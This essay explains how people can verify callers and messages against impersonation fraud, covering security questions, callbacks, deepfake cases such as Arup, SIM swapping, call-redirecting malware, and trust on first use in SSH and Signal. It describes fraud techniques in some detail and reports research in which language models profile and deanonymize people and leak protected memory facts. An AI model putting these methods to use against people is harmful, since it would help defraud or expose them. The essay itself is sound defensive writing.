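Websites have long used personal questions to let people back into their accounts, so researchers have been able to measure both kinds of error. Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009), in *It's no secret*, tested the questions that AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo used for their email services. Participants answered the questions, and then their acquaintances tried to guess the answers. Acquaintances whom the participants would not have trusted with their email passwords guessed 17% of the answers correctly. Those they did trust guessed 28%, according to Memex's *Are Your "Secret Questions" Too Easily Answered?*,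 which puts the number of participants at 130.

A stranger could guess 13% of the answers within five attempts by trying the ones that other participants gave most often, although this was partly because the participants lived in the same area. Participants forgot 20% of their own answers within six months.

In *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, Bonneau, Caron and colleagues (2015) found the same problems on a much larger scale at Google. They analysed hundreds of millions of answers to security questions and about 11 million account recovery attempts. About 40% of English-speaking users in the United States could not recall their answers when they needed them. Some people had given false answers to make guessing harder, but they tended to invent the same ones, which made guessing easier.

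Bursztein and Caron's summary of this research, *New Research* (2015), reports that a single guess of "pizza" would match 19.7% of English-speaking users' answers about their favourite food. Users often forgot the answers to harder questions. Only 55% of American users recalled their first phone number, and 9% of users recalled a frequent flyer number. Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea* gives the success rate for favourite food as 74% after a month, 53% after three months and 47% after a year, as memories faded or tastes changed.

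Not all of this applies to two friends on the telephone. A website asks millions of people the same few questions, so an attacker can prepare a list of popular answers, whereas a friend can ask about anything they have done together. Software may also reject a correct answer because of its format, such as a phone number typed without the area code, while a friend will accept "that fish place by the station". The 40% failure rate therefore probably overstates how often a friend would fail a question about last weekend.

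The acquaintances' results are more relevant, and they suggest that people close to the daughter, such as a former partner or a cousin, could answer many questions that a stranger could not. Details too trivial for outsiders to know are also often too trivial for friends to remember. People forget answers over time, which is a reason to ask about recent events. This is possible in a live conversation but not with a website's fixed questions.

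### What language models can find out

In 2009, a criminal had to spend hours reading about each victim to know as much as an acquaintance would. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that this work protected ordinary people, because attackers could either study a few targets closely or attack millions crudely. Language models can do that reading for the attacker.

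The researchers tested this on emails from 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company whose correspondence became public after its collapse. They gave a model all the emails each employee had sent or received and asked it to describe the people that employee corresponded with. From cues spread over many messages, the model inferred that one man was married to one correspondent and having an affair with another. Only one of the models they tried could do this reliably, and processing all 150 mailboxes would have cost several thousand dollars at the time, though they expected the price to fall. In another test, models examined 540 photos from one researcher's phone and recovered relatives' identities, dates of birth and addresses, as well as the researcher's travels and a medical detail from a scanned invoice.

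A mailbox contains answers to many possible questions. Ryan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EnronQA*, used language models to write 528,304 questions about 103,638 of the Enron emails, or roughly 3,500 for each employee. The researchers rejected questions that two models could answer without the relevant email, so a low score was almost guaranteed for models that could not see the emails. Those models scored below 5%, which therefore offers little reassurance to people who ask about private matters, and a criminal who has taken over an account can look up the answers in the emails anyway.

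Other attacks need only public information. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that takes a person's name and affiliation and compiles a profile from the web. More than 90% of the facts in the profiles were accurate, and each profile took less than ten minutes and cost under $3. The paper assumes that the name and affiliation come from sites such as Google Scholar, which lists academic publications. People listed there probably have larger public records than most, so the program might find less about a retired plumber.

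The program also combines facts that seem harmless on their own. In one of the paper's examples, a student posts a conference acceptance email with the names hidden, and later praises the food near campus. The second post reveals the student's city, which has only one university. The conference's public list of accepted papers then identifies the student.

Posting under a false name offers less protection than it used to. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the identifying details, and asked a language model with web access to identify them. It correctly identified 67% of them, and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. People who openly link their accounts are probably easier to identify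 than people who are trying to hide. Still, a disastrous family dinner may no longer be safe to ask about if the daughter has told the story on an anonymous forum.

Assistants that store people's memories could become another source of leaks. *MemArena* (2026) gave two small language models private facts about a device's owner, along with requests from people who were not allowed to have them. The models disclosed 94–99% of the protected facts, which left little room to measure whether impersonating the owner would extract more. Both models were of a kind that can run on a personal device, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

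None of these experiments had software answer a suspicious friend's question during a call. But criminals already use personal details to sound genuine. A participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* described fraudsters who used information from data breaches to take money from her boyfriend through Apple Pay.

### A bad question and a good one

Suppose the mother asks her caller, "Where did we go on holiday last summer?" The trip was recent, so the daughter will certainly remember it, but so will the neighbours who fed the cat. The airline's confirmation is still in the daughter's email, and she has probably posted photographs of the beach. An impostor who has found none of this can still guess "Spain" and have a fair chance of being right.

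Now suppose the mother asks, "What did I drop behind the cooker when you were here on Sunday?" The answer is the lid of the pepper mill. Only the two of them were in the kitchen, and the daughter laughed about it, so she is likely to remember. An impostor would have to guess from hundreds of possible objects, and there is probably no booking, receipt or photograph to search for the answer. But if the mother later texted "Found the lid!", the answer is in writing and she needs another question.

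She can also spoil a good question by putting the answer in it. If she asks "Was it the pepper mill lid?", the caller only has to say yes. Questions about opinions are risky because an impersonator may be able to guess the answer. Buterin suggests asking what a friend thought of a film that you both saw and the friend disliked, but a reply such as "too long" fits many films, and a language model that had read the friend's other reviews could make an informed guess. An odd incident is harder to infer from someone's general tastes.

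The Ferrari executive's question was about a recent event and had a huge number of possible answers. But people often follow up a book recommendation with a message or a link, which an impostor with access to Vigna's account could have found. Colleagues who mostly communicate in writing share fewer memories than relatives do, and will find it hard to think of one that was never written down. This matters because the fraud victims interviewed by Zhang, Xian and Schaub more readily believed impersonations of people they knew only moderately well.

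Even the question about the lid does not prevent a relay attack. While the mother waits, an accomplice can ring the daughter in the mother's cloned voice and ask, "What was it I dropped on Sunday?" This may work better than asking for a code word, because it sounds like ordinary conversation, while a request for a code word would remind the daughter of fraud.

### When the real person cannot remember

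The daughter may not have noticed the lid, or may be too shaken by a real accident to think about it. The mother may also have misremembered. An impostor can exploit this by sobbing that she can't think straight, so the mother should not accept forgetting as an answer. Buterin advises asking three more questions when someone claims to have forgotten.

He does not say how many of the answers must be right, though requiring all of them can shut out many genuine users. In Google's data, the questions users remembered best were city of birth and father's middle name, with recall rates of 79% and 74%. Requiring both would reduce an attacker's chance of success within ten guesses to 1%, but only 59% of genuine users would pass.

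A friend can be more flexible. To compare the rules using invented numbers, suppose the real daughter has a 75% chance of answering each question correctly, an impostor has a 5% chance, and success on one question does not affect the next.

| Rule | Real daughter passes | Impostor passes |
|---|---|---|
| One question, answered correctly | 75% | 5% |
| Two questions, both correct | 56% | 0.25% |
| Four questions, at least one correct | 99.6% | 18.5% |
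| Four questions, at least two correct | 95% | 1.4% |

Asking four questions and requiring two correct answers is better for both purposes than asking one. The calculation is too optimistic if all four answers are recorded in the same place, since an impostor who has read the family chat may know every one. The mother can reduce this risk by choosing memories from different occasions, including some that nobody would have written about.

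A frightened mother must invent several questions, remember the answers and judge the replies while someone is crying on the line. A code word is easier to use at that moment. If the caller cannot answer enough questions, the mother should ring her daughter's usual number before she sends any money, as she would after a wrong code word.

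## When does checking through a second channel work?

Out-of-band confirmation means checking a request through a channel other than the one it arrived on. One form is the callback, in which a person ends the contact and calls a number already on record, as the mother does when she hangs up and rings her daughter's usual number. Her trust anchor is the number in her address book, so she does not need a code word or a shared memory, and she does not have to judge the voice.

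### The five steps

1. Stop. The mother ends the call and does nothing that the caller asked for.
2. Find contact details that the caller did not supply, such as the number she saved for her daughter years ago.
3. Make contact, by placing a new call herself.
4. Repeat the request. She tells her daughter how much money the caller wanted and where it was to go, and asks whether the request was hers.
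5. Wait for an answer, and pay only after a clear yes.

Skipping any of these gives an impostor an opportunity. If the mother stays on the line, the caller controls what she hears and can object when she reaches for another phone. Deborah Del Mastro, whose fake kidnapper kept her talking for five hours, rang her daughter only after wiring the money.

Checking through a second channel fails if the phone number comes from the impersonator, because it will reach an accomplice. Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, tested something close to this on 644 older Americans with an average age of about 86. They invented a government agency and wrote to the participants about suspicious activity on their benefits files, giving a free telephone number and a website for confirming their details. They also had an agent phone every participant.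 Seventeen people called the number in the letter, and 12 of them were taken in, meaning they cooperated without scepticism or gave away personal information. Of the 186 who answered the agent's calls, 94 were taken in.

Calling the supplied number clearly did not protect people, but it probably did not make them more gullible either. The people who called had already taken the letter seriously enough to act on it, and there were only 17 of them, so the difference between 71% and 51% could be chance.

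Looking someone up doesn't replace speaking to them, because an impostor can use a real person's name. The mother also has to place the call herself. If she tells the caller "I'll ring you back" and her phone rings a moment later showing her daughter's name, the impostor may have spoofed the number to reach her before she could call.

Repeating the details during the check matters most when part of the request is genuine. Suppose an employee emails the payroll office about his new bank account, and a criminal who controls his mailbox changes the account number in the email. If the payroll clerk rings him and asks only "Did you email me?", he will truthfully say yes. He can spot the fraud only if she reads the number aloud.

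Checking through a second channel can prevent a loss only if people wait for the answer before they act. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026) describes a chief executive who authorised a $36.3 million transfer after a WhatsApp call from someone posing as the company's chairman. He discovered the fraud when he later checked on the supposed acquisition. Police seized millions of dollars, but recovering the full sum remained difficult.

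### The Arup fraud

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, the British engineering company, received an email, seemingly from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected phishing, according to SC Media, but the fraudsters then invited him to a group video meeting.

In the meeting he saw and heard the finance chief and other colleagues, and he put his doubts aside. HKFP's *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) reported that, according to Hong Kong police, everyone there except the employee was an imitation. The fraudsters had worked from public YouTube video and audio of the executives.

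The scammers had also recorded the meeting in advance, so nobody on the screen could have answered a question. The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* explains why the recording went unnoticed. The false finance chief spent most of the meeting giving instructions about investments and transfers, then left in a hurry. A senior police inspector pointed out that subordinates generally do not interrupt their superiors.

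The fraudsters continued by instant message, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator that describes the case without naming the company. The Standard reports that they also used one-to-one video calls with Hong Kong staff. This is hard to reconcile with the official statement that the employee never interacted with the fraudsters on video, unless these calls were also recordings.

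Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts. He learned that he had been tricked when he checked with the head office in Britain, according to *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024). The police received a report on 29 January.

The employee had doubted the email, then saw what looked like confirmation in another medium, which is roughly what a cautious person hopes for. The email, a group video meeting and instant messages eventually all agreed, but the same people controlled all of them. The meeting wasn't a second channel, even though it used a different medium, because he reached it through an invitation from the person he doubted.

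A call to the finance chief's number in the company directory would probably have ended the Arup fraud. In the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said that the attackers had not compromised any of the company's systems. The real executives could therefore still be reached at their usual numbers, and the check worked once the employee made it. The transfers averaged about HK$13 million, so even a call after the first transfer would have saved most of the money.

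Asking a question in the meeting might also have exposed the recording, but this is a weaker defence now that software can animate a face and voice live. After the fraud, Greig spent about 45 minutes trying to make a live deepfake of himself with free software, and did not find the result very convincing. A more skilled criminal could do better, but a callback does not depend on how good the imitation is.

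### When the impostor supplies the second channel

American prosecutors allege that one group built its whole method around false confirmation. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announces charges against three men. They await extradition, and no court has yet tested the allegations. The department now uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, following a presidential order, according to Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026). Prosecutors put the losses at about US$129 million, including $4.8 million from a hospital system in Missouri.

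*Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the indictment, describes the alleged method. In October 2024 an employee of a New York investment bank received an email, supposedly from the chief executive, about a deal in progress. It came through an electronic signature service with a confidentiality agreement attached, and it named an outside lawyer for the employee to call. The group typically followed such emails with a phone or video call in which they used AI to imitate the chief executive. The "lawyer" was a member of the group, who eventually told the employee where to send the money.

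A lawyer who already knows about the deal seems to confirm it independently. The group generally used the names of real lawyers at large firms, so an employee searching for the name would probably have found a real lawyer. But to verify the deal, the employee would have had to ring the law firm's switchboard, using a number from the firm's own website, and ask the lawyer about it.

The group had also prepared for employees who wanted to consult a colleague. One of the accused allegedly kept a handwritten script for the person playing the lawyer. If the employee asked whether anyone else had signed a confidentiality agreement, the lawyer was to answer "not yet" and add that the chief executive had expected the question. The New York employee authorised a payment of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it, which shows that company payment controls can catch a fraud that one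 deceived person has missed.

Criminals who impersonate American officials usually send a text message first and almost immediately ask to continue on an encrypted app such as Signal, according to the FBI. The encryption then protects a conversation with the impostor, although the move may feel safer to the target. The FBI advises people to confirm a new number or account through one they have already confirmed.

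### The arithmetic of independence

Two channels protect much better than one if they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that criminals control each channel 1% of the time. If the two channels are independent, criminals control both in 1% of 1% of cases, or one in 10,000. Now suppose that controlling one channel gives them a 30% chance of controlling the other. They then control both in 30% of 1% of cases, or 30 in 10,000.

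The chance that both channels fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. The table shows this calculation for several second channels when the first channel fails in 100 cases out of 10,000.

| Second channel | Chance it fails once the first has failed | Both fail, per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied by the impostor | 100% | 100 |
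| Shares causes of failure with the first | 30% | 30 |
| Independent but easier to attack | 5% | 5 |
| Independent | 1% | 1 |

Checking through a second channel adds nothing if the impostor supplies that channel, as happened at Arup. A channel that criminals control 5% of the time, whether or not they have taken the first, is a better choice than one they control only 1% of the time overall but 30% of the time after taking the first. A mother who wants to check a message from her daughter's phone may therefore do better to ring the daughter's office than to use the most secure app on that phone.

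The calculation is different for someone already dealing with an impostor. She is in one of the 100 bad cases, so her check will fail either 1 or 30 times in 100. Nobody has measured the real percentages, which must vary widely with the criminal's method. Spoofing a call gives the criminal no control over the daughter's real phone, but a criminal who has stolen the phone may control everything on it.

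### Why two channels fail together

Most people keep their calls, texts, email and messaging apps on one phone. If a thief takes the daughter's phone while it is unlocked, the mother may receive a WhatsApp message asking for money, check by text, and get a reassuring reply from the same thief. Malicious software on the phone can create a similar problem without a theft.

SIM swapping can give a criminal control of several channels that seem separate. The criminal receives the daughter's calls and texts. Many online services send sign-in and password-reset codes by text, so the criminal may also be able to take over her email and messaging accounts. The daughter's own phone loses mobile service, which she may mistake for a network fault, and she can't easily ring her mother to warn her. The mother can get round the swap by calling a landline or someone who is with her daughter.

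With call forwarding, a criminal can receive calls made to the daughter's correct number while her SIM card stays in place. The criminal might turn it on by getting into her phone company account or by persuading her to dial a code that changes her settings. She can still make calls and use the internet, so she may notice nothing for some time.

A callback can also fail because the phone making it is compromised. *HearMeOut* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,017 malicious Android apps that victims in South Korea had reported between 2018 and 2021. Most posed as banking apps, and fraudsters used offers such as cheaper loans to persuade people to install them. When a victim dialled a bank's real number, 978 of the apps could connect the call to the fraudsters instead. On average, each app redirected calls made to 791 numbers.

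These apps exploited an Android feature that notified approved apps of an outgoing call and let them change the number before the call connected. More than half could cover the screen with a fake call display showing the number the victim had meant to dial. About half played a recorded greeting like the one a bank's customers hear. Some also redirected calls made to the national directory service, so a victim who rang to check the bank's number reached the fraudsters again.

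Kim and colleagues then tried the technique on volunteers, with a staff member playing the fraudster. Of the participants with no special protection, 87% were fooled and about 70% disclosed personal information. None of the 22 people whose phones displayed a warning about the redirection was fooled. The volunteers had followed the standard advice to call the genuine number, so the experiment shows that a callback can fail badly on an infected phone.

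The apps mostly targeted banks, lenders and government agencies, so they would not have diverted an ordinary call to a daughter. Paganini (2024), in *New version of Android malware FakeCall redirects bank calls to scammers*, reported a newer program that diverted calls in the same way. Anyone who has recently installed an app at a stranger's request is safer calling back from somebody else's phone.

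A callback can fail if the phone number comes from a hijacked email account. The criminal sends a request from a colleague's real address and puts a new number in the signature. An employee who rings that number will hear a convincing voice confirm the request. Replying to the email to ask whether it is genuine doesn't help either, because the criminal will answer. Messaging accounts carry the same risk. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Social Media Impersonation Scams Involving Compromised Whatsapp Accounts* (2026) counts at least 128 cases since September in which scammers took over an account and asked for money in its owner's name. The employee should call a number that was on record before the request arrived.

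### Could the voice on the callback be a clone too?

A callback can protect the mother even if a criminal can clone her daughter's voice perfectly. She relies on the telephone network to connect her to the phone that has her daughter's number, rather than on recognising the voice. Cloning a voice does not change where a call goes, so the impostor still has to divert the call or get hold of the phone.

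The objection does apply once a criminal has done one of those things. With a SIM swap and a voice clone, the criminal can answer the daughter's number in the daughter's voice, and the mother will probably feel more certain than before she rang. Before cheap cloning, the wrong voice might have revealed the diversion. Callbacks no longer have that backup, so for a large sum the mother should also ask for the code word during the callback.

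A callback also resists the relay attack better than a code word does. When the mother rings the correct number and reaches her daughter directly, no impostor is relaying their words, and the daughter can say that she never asked for money.

### How often do people call back?

There is little evidence on this. Many of the older adults LaRubbio and colleagues interviewed said they already contacted relatives directly to check suspicious information. One had a good plan for a supposed family emergency: "I'd ask the caller, who else in our family knows about this". She would then ring that person on a number she chose herself, although the caller would have supplied the name. The researchers did not observe how often anyone carried out such a plan.

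Yu and colleagues found that 97 of the 203 people who spoke to their false agent were sceptical and disclosed nothing, but they counted refusals and doubtful questions, not calls to a genuine agency. Kim and colleagues had participants ring a genuine number as part of the experiment. Neither study shows how many people would look up a number and ring it unprompted.

The Arup employee, the Singapore chief executive and Del Mastro all discovered the fraud by checking, but only after the money had gone. These cases show that a check can expose an impostor and that intelligent people put it off. We can't tell from them how often callbacks prevent losses, because someone who rings first and loses nothing has much less reason to contact the police or a reporter.

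### When the daughter does not answer

Some of LaRubbio's participants worried that a callback would be useless if they could not reach their relatives at once. The mother can learn very little from an unanswered call, because her daughter could be in an ambulance, in a meeting or on a plane, or an accomplice may be keeping her line busy. The mother should treat the check as unfinished and try someone else.

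This is easier if the family has agreed on backup contacts in advance, such as a flatmate, a close friend or the switchboard at work. They also make the check more independent, because the family can reach them without relying on the daughter's phone. Del Mastro's daughter was at work throughout the supposed kidnapping, so a colleague could have seen that she was safe.

Callers who demand secrecy are trying to stop the victim from asking anyone else for help. But the victim can call back the person who supposedly made the request without breaking a confidence. If a daughter really has asked her mother not to tell her father about an accident, she can hardly object when her mother rings her. A finance chief working on a secret acquisition reveals nothing by taking a call on his usual number. A caller who forbids even that call is asking the victim not to check at all.

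Checking through a second channel is harder when a caller threatens violence if the victim hangs up. A parent may still be able to start the check without ending the call, by texting her daughter from another device or showing a note to someone nearby. But she may be too frightened to try, and no study has tested whether people can do either in this situation.

Real emergencies are the main reason to keep the procedure short. A nurse calling about an accident will use an unfamiliar number, and the daughter may be unable to speak. The mother can ask which hospital it is, find its number herself and ring the ward. This takes a few minutes, and she can set off for the hospital while she waits on the line. Refusing all unknown calls would be simpler, but focus group participants who did so had missed urgent medical messages. The callback lets her hear the news and act on it, as long as she sends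 no money until someone she has reached herself confirms the request.

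## What does a familiar number, account or key prove?

Calling back on a saved number protects against impersonation only if the number belongs to the right person, and few people ever checked the numbers they saved. A mother might type in her daughter's number as her daughter reads it out, but save the plumber's number after a man rings about the boiler, without checking who he was. The second case is trust on first use, which means accepting the key, number or account seen at first contact and becoming suspicious only if it changes.

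### From SSH to the contact list

SSH, a program for logging in to distant computers, is a simple example of the method. Each server keeps a private key secret and uses it to make signatures. It gives a matching public key to anyone who connects, so they can check those signatures. Suppose a student connects to her university's server for the first time.

1. The server sends its public key and signs some data from this particular session. An impostor could copy the key but could not make the signature.
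2. The student's laptop has no record of the server, so SSH shows her a fingerprint, a short string computed from the key, and asks whether to continue.
3. She types "yes", and SSH saves the key beside the server's name.
4. On later visits SSH compares the key it receives with the saved one. If they match, she sees no message about it.
5. If they differ, SSH displays a large warning and breaks off the connection, as Neef and Wisiol (2022), in *Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?*, describe.

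A phone's contact list is a cruder version. When a call comes in, the phone displays the name saved with that number. There is no signature to check, so a spoofed number brings up the same name. For a new number, the phone shows digits that the mother doesn't recognise, without any warning. Mobile companies also reissue abandoned numbers, so the phone could show her daughter's name when a stranger rings.

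Messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal work more like SSH. When two people first exchange messages, each app fetches the other person's public key from the company's server and accepts it without asking the user. If the key later changes, the app can show a notice in the chat. Faking a caller ID does not help an impostor on these apps, because it does not give them the private key.

### The same party as before

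A match shows only that the party is the same one as before, not who that party is. The mother can link the number to her daughter because she saved it while her daughter was standing in the kitchen. Signal lets users compare a safety number, a string computed from both people's public keys, but its help page, *What is a safety number?*, states that this "does not verify anyone's identity".

A familiar number, account or key can be useful even when the person behind it is unknown. For example, a journalist may have a source who has sent accurate documents under a pseudonym for two years. The journalist does not know who the source is, but a matching key is good evidence that a new document comes from the same source.

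Sometimes a match proves less than that. *SSH Key Management Challenges and Requirements* (Ylonen, 2019) describes a technically skilled organisation in which 30,000 computers shared one key. A match there showed only that the user had reached one of the 30,000. A thief with the daughter's unlocked phone also has her keys, so the mother's app will show a match.

### Why it spread

Tatu Ylonen created SSH in 1995, when no organisation certified the keys of ordinary servers. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006), the standard that sets out SSH's design, describes two ways for a laptop to know a server's key. A central authority can certify every server, so the laptop needs to store only the authority's key, but somebody has to run the authority and everyone depends on it. Alternatively, each laptop can keep its own list of servers' keys, which requires no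 central body or outside coordination.

The SSH standard acknowledges that an unchecked first connection is open to interception, and it advises programmers not to allow one by default. It still permits such connections because the working group believed that people would not adopt a program that was hard to use, and that even unchecked connections were much safer than the older login programs SSH was replacing. Contact lists and messaging apps take even less effort. Saving a number takes a few seconds, and the app saves a key automatically.

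The method also makes interception harder. An attacker who starts after the first connection triggers the warning. One who intercepted the first connection has to intercept every later one too, or the genuine key will appear and trigger it. Financial Cryptography's *Say it ain't so?* (2008), a blog post defending SSH, argued that the program had protected people in this way for a decade, using only information they probably already had. Its opponents, who preferred central authorities, objected that the first connection remained unprotected.

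### When the first contact is the impostor

Their objection is strongest when the impostor starts the relationship. The FBI's December 2025 warning describes a campaign, dating back to at least 2023, in which impostors have posed as members of Congress and as White House, cabinet and state officials. In one sample text, the sender proposes a Signal call and supplies the number to use. If the target accepts, the app stores the impostor's key as it would any other contact's. The target will then get no key-change notice that could expose the fraud as long as the impostor keeps the same phone.

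The impostor then talks about a subject the target knows well, and may offer a meeting with the president or mention a seat on a company's board. After a week of this the account feels familiar, but the messages show only that the same party wrote them all. The impostor asks some targets for money or a copy of their passport, and asks others to introduce the "official" to an associate, who would then meet the impostor through someone they trust.

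The mother's phone would list a false official and her daughter in the same way. Contact lists and messaging apps don't normally record whether the owner got a number in person or from an unexpected text, and a year later the owner may not remember. Calling the official's office can confirm a number that came from an unexpected text, and it takes little effort to write "given in person" beside a number that was.

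### When a key or number changes

Most changes to a Signal safety number are harmless. The number changes whenever a contact reinstalls the app or moves to another phone, because the app generates a new key (Alatawi and Saxena, 2024). It also changes if an interceptor substitutes a false key, and the user sees the same notice in both cases.

How much attention the notice deserves depends on how often each cause occurs. Suppose a user has 50 contacts and each changes phone every three years. That produces about 17 harmless warnings a year (50 ÷ 3). If attackers strike one contact in 100,000 each year, this user can expect 0.0005 attacks a year, or one every 2,000 years. That is roughly 33,000 harmless warnings for each attack. The ratio is the same for someone with 500 contacts, who would see ten times as many of both.

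The attack rate in this example is invented. At that rate, an ordinary user who called the contact after every warning would make about 33,000 calls to find one interceptor. Some people face a much higher rate. If attackers attack one in every 100 of a dissident's contacts each year, about one warning in 34 comes from an attack, and calling the contact each time becomes reasonable.

A warning is more informative when something else is odd. Suppose that one in 1,000 people with a new phone urgently asks for money the same day, and that every attacker does. About 33 of the 33,000 harmless changes would then be followed by a request, as would the one made by an attacker. Someone who calls back only when a changed key and a request for money arrive together would need about 34 calls to catch the attacker.

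#### What people do with the warnings

Gutmann (2011), in *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?*, planned to test whether people would notice a false key whose fingerprint closely resembled the real one. To get a baseline, he asked support staff at two large organisations, with several thousand computer-literate users, how many had called or emailed to verify a server's key when it changed. The staff could not recall or find a record of a single case in several years. Gutmann abandoned the experiment because people who did not check completely different fingerprints could hardly do worse with similar ones.

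Support staff may have forgotten some enquiries, and a few users may have asked a colleague instead. But even a few dozen forgotten calls would be very few for several thousand people over several years. These users were more able than most to understand the warning, so lack of technical skill is a poor explanation for what they did. They had work to do on the server, and past changes had probably been harmless.

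Harmless key changes are far more common in large organisations than among friends. Ylonen estimates that a company with 100,000 servers may easily reinstall 2,000 of them in a day, typically with new keys. At that rate, each server's key would change about seven times a year on average. He concludes that trust on first use works well for small, stable groups of technically skilled users but gives little security in large, changing ones. A family is small and fairly stable, but few families would call themselves technically skilled.

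In *When Signal hits the fan*, Schröder and colleagues (2016) simulated an attack on the service that distributes keys for the messaging app Signal and observed how 28 participants responded. Most failed to compare keys correctly with the person they were talking to, even though, unlike someone using the app to arrange dinner, they had been given a reason to think about security.

*Crying Wolf*, whose abstract Schneier reproduces in *Too Many Security Warnings Results in Complacency*, studied the warnings that browsers show when they cannot validate a website's identity. These warnings often appear in harmless situations, but occasionally they mean that someone is intercepting the connection. In a laboratory test with 100 participants, two redesigned warnings worked significantly better than those in three popular browsers, but far too many people still behaved dangerously whichever warning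 they saw.

Ylonen points out that strictly blocking SSH connections after a key change can cut staff off from a server and halt a company's work because somebody reinstalled a machine. Instead of blocking messages after every change, Signal requires the user's approval only if they have marked that contact's safety number as verified. Wu, Gattrell and colleagues, who redesigned Signal's notices in three phases, object to judging a warning by how many people obey it. Because checking takes time and not every conversation is worth protecting, they tried to help users understand the risk and decide for themselves. Their approach makes sense because the stakes vary. A person who ignores a notice about a tennis partner is probably making a sensible choice, but should check before sending that partner the deposit on a house.

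#### Making a change look like a first contact

Attackers can sometimes avoid the stronger warning. Gutmann describes a program that intercepted SSH connections and advertised a different version of the protocol from the one the server used. The two versions had different keys, so the user's computer had no saved key to compare. The user saw the routine question about a new key instead of the large warning about a changed one.

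A text saying "Mum, this is my new number" does the same to a contact list. The mother's phone shows a new conversation beside the old one with no sign that the two conflict, so she has to notice this herself.

### When criminals take over the account

Trust on first use gives no protection if the criminal is using the genuine account. In March 2026 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US government's cyber defence agency, warned of a worldwide campaign to take over messaging accounts. Their *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) reports that people associated with Russian intelligence had got into thousands of individual accounts. They targeted officials, military personnel, political figures and journalists, mainly on Signal. They got in by posing as the app's support staff and asking users for access, without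 breaking the encryption.

One of their messages warned of suspicious activity and told the target to enter a verification code into a "Signal Security Support Chatbot". It added, "Don't tell anyone the code. Not even Signal employees." A target who had followed that advice fully, by withholding the code from the chatbot too, would have been safe.

The intruders used two methods. In a full takeover, they got the target's verification code and PIN, registered the account on their own phone and locked the owner out. In the quieter method, they persuaded the owner to link one of the intruders' devices to the account. Signal and WhatsApp let people link a laptop so they can read their messages there as well as on a phone. The owner normally approves the laptop by scanning a QR code, but a criminal can disguise the code for their own device as something else.

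*Signals of Trouble* (Black, 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence team, describes web pages that looked identical to real Signal group invitations. The pages replaced the instruction to join the group with one to link the attacker's device. Once the device was linked, the target's new messages arrived on both devices at once. Black warns that such an intrusion can go unnoticed for long periods because no central system monitors for it.

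When an attacker links a device to someone's account, the account looks unchanged because the app treats the device as approved by the owner. The owner can still log in, and contacts see the same name, number, photograph and conversation. On Signal, the safety number also stays the same, because a linked device receives a copy of the account's existing key.

| Event on Signal | Owner keeps access | Contacts' safety number changes |
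|---|---|---|
| Owner buys a new phone and sets up the app afresh | Yes | Yes |
| Criminal takes over the account completely | No | Yes |
| Criminal links an extra device | Yes | No |

A key-change notice appears when the daughter buys a new phone, but not when a spy reads her messages through a device she linked by mistake. Comparing safety numbers, or having software compare the keys, can expose an interceptor between two accounts, but neither method detects a mistakenly linked device.

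The owner can check the list of linked devices in the app's settings and remove any that look unfamiliar, but few people look without a reason. The Singapore Police Force's *Police advisory involving the compromise of WhatsApp accounts* (2026) describes criminals who asked people to vote in a contest and then "verify" their votes with a code, which actually authorised the criminals' devices. The victims found out only when friends told them about strange requests.

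Apps could alert the owner whenever someone links a device. The nearest evidence comes from *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2024), an experiment with 229 participants on messages that report a new sign-in to an online account. Participants recognised sign-ins they had made themselves but needed more help to stop malicious ones. Criminals also imitate these alerts. In one fake alert that the FBI and CISA reproduce, the sender claimed that a Samsung phone in Ukraine had connected to the target's account and told the target to reply to cancel the connection.

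### Hijacked accounts in Hong Kong

Ordinary fraudsters use the same methods. Hong Kong police handled 1,993 WhatsApp hijackings between January and July 2026, 170% more than in the same months of 2025, according to RTHK's *Warning for WhatsApp users as hijacking scams jump* (2026), but reported losses fell by 22.7% to HK$146.3 million. A chief inspector told the broadcaster that the criminals used no new technology to get in. They sent text messages with a link, claiming that the recipient's account was about to be suspended.

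These figures allow a rough check on the invented attack rate. Hong Kong has about 7.5 million people, so police record about one hijacking a year for every 2,200 residents. If contacts change phones every three years, about one key-change warning in 730 would come from a hijacking, assuming every hijacking triggers a warning and is reported. Hijackings through linked devices, which don't trigger the warning, lower the true share, while unreported cases raise it. Hijackings would still cause few of the warnings, but far more than one in 33,000.

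Criminals who hijack a messaging account can read years of conversation. The Standard's *WhatsApp hijacking cases surge 154% to 2,020*, whose figures cover all messaging apps, quotes a police superintendent saying that they study the chat history to copy how the owner writes. A finance manager at an investment company lost HK$12.2 million by following instructions from a supervisor's hijacked account. Most requests are smaller and more ordinary. In The Standard's *Watch out 28 Hongkongers lose 650k in new WhatsApp scam wave*, a woman sent HK$130,000 to someone using her husband's account, and a tenant paid more than HK$40,000 after his "landlord" offered a discount for paying three months' rent in advance.

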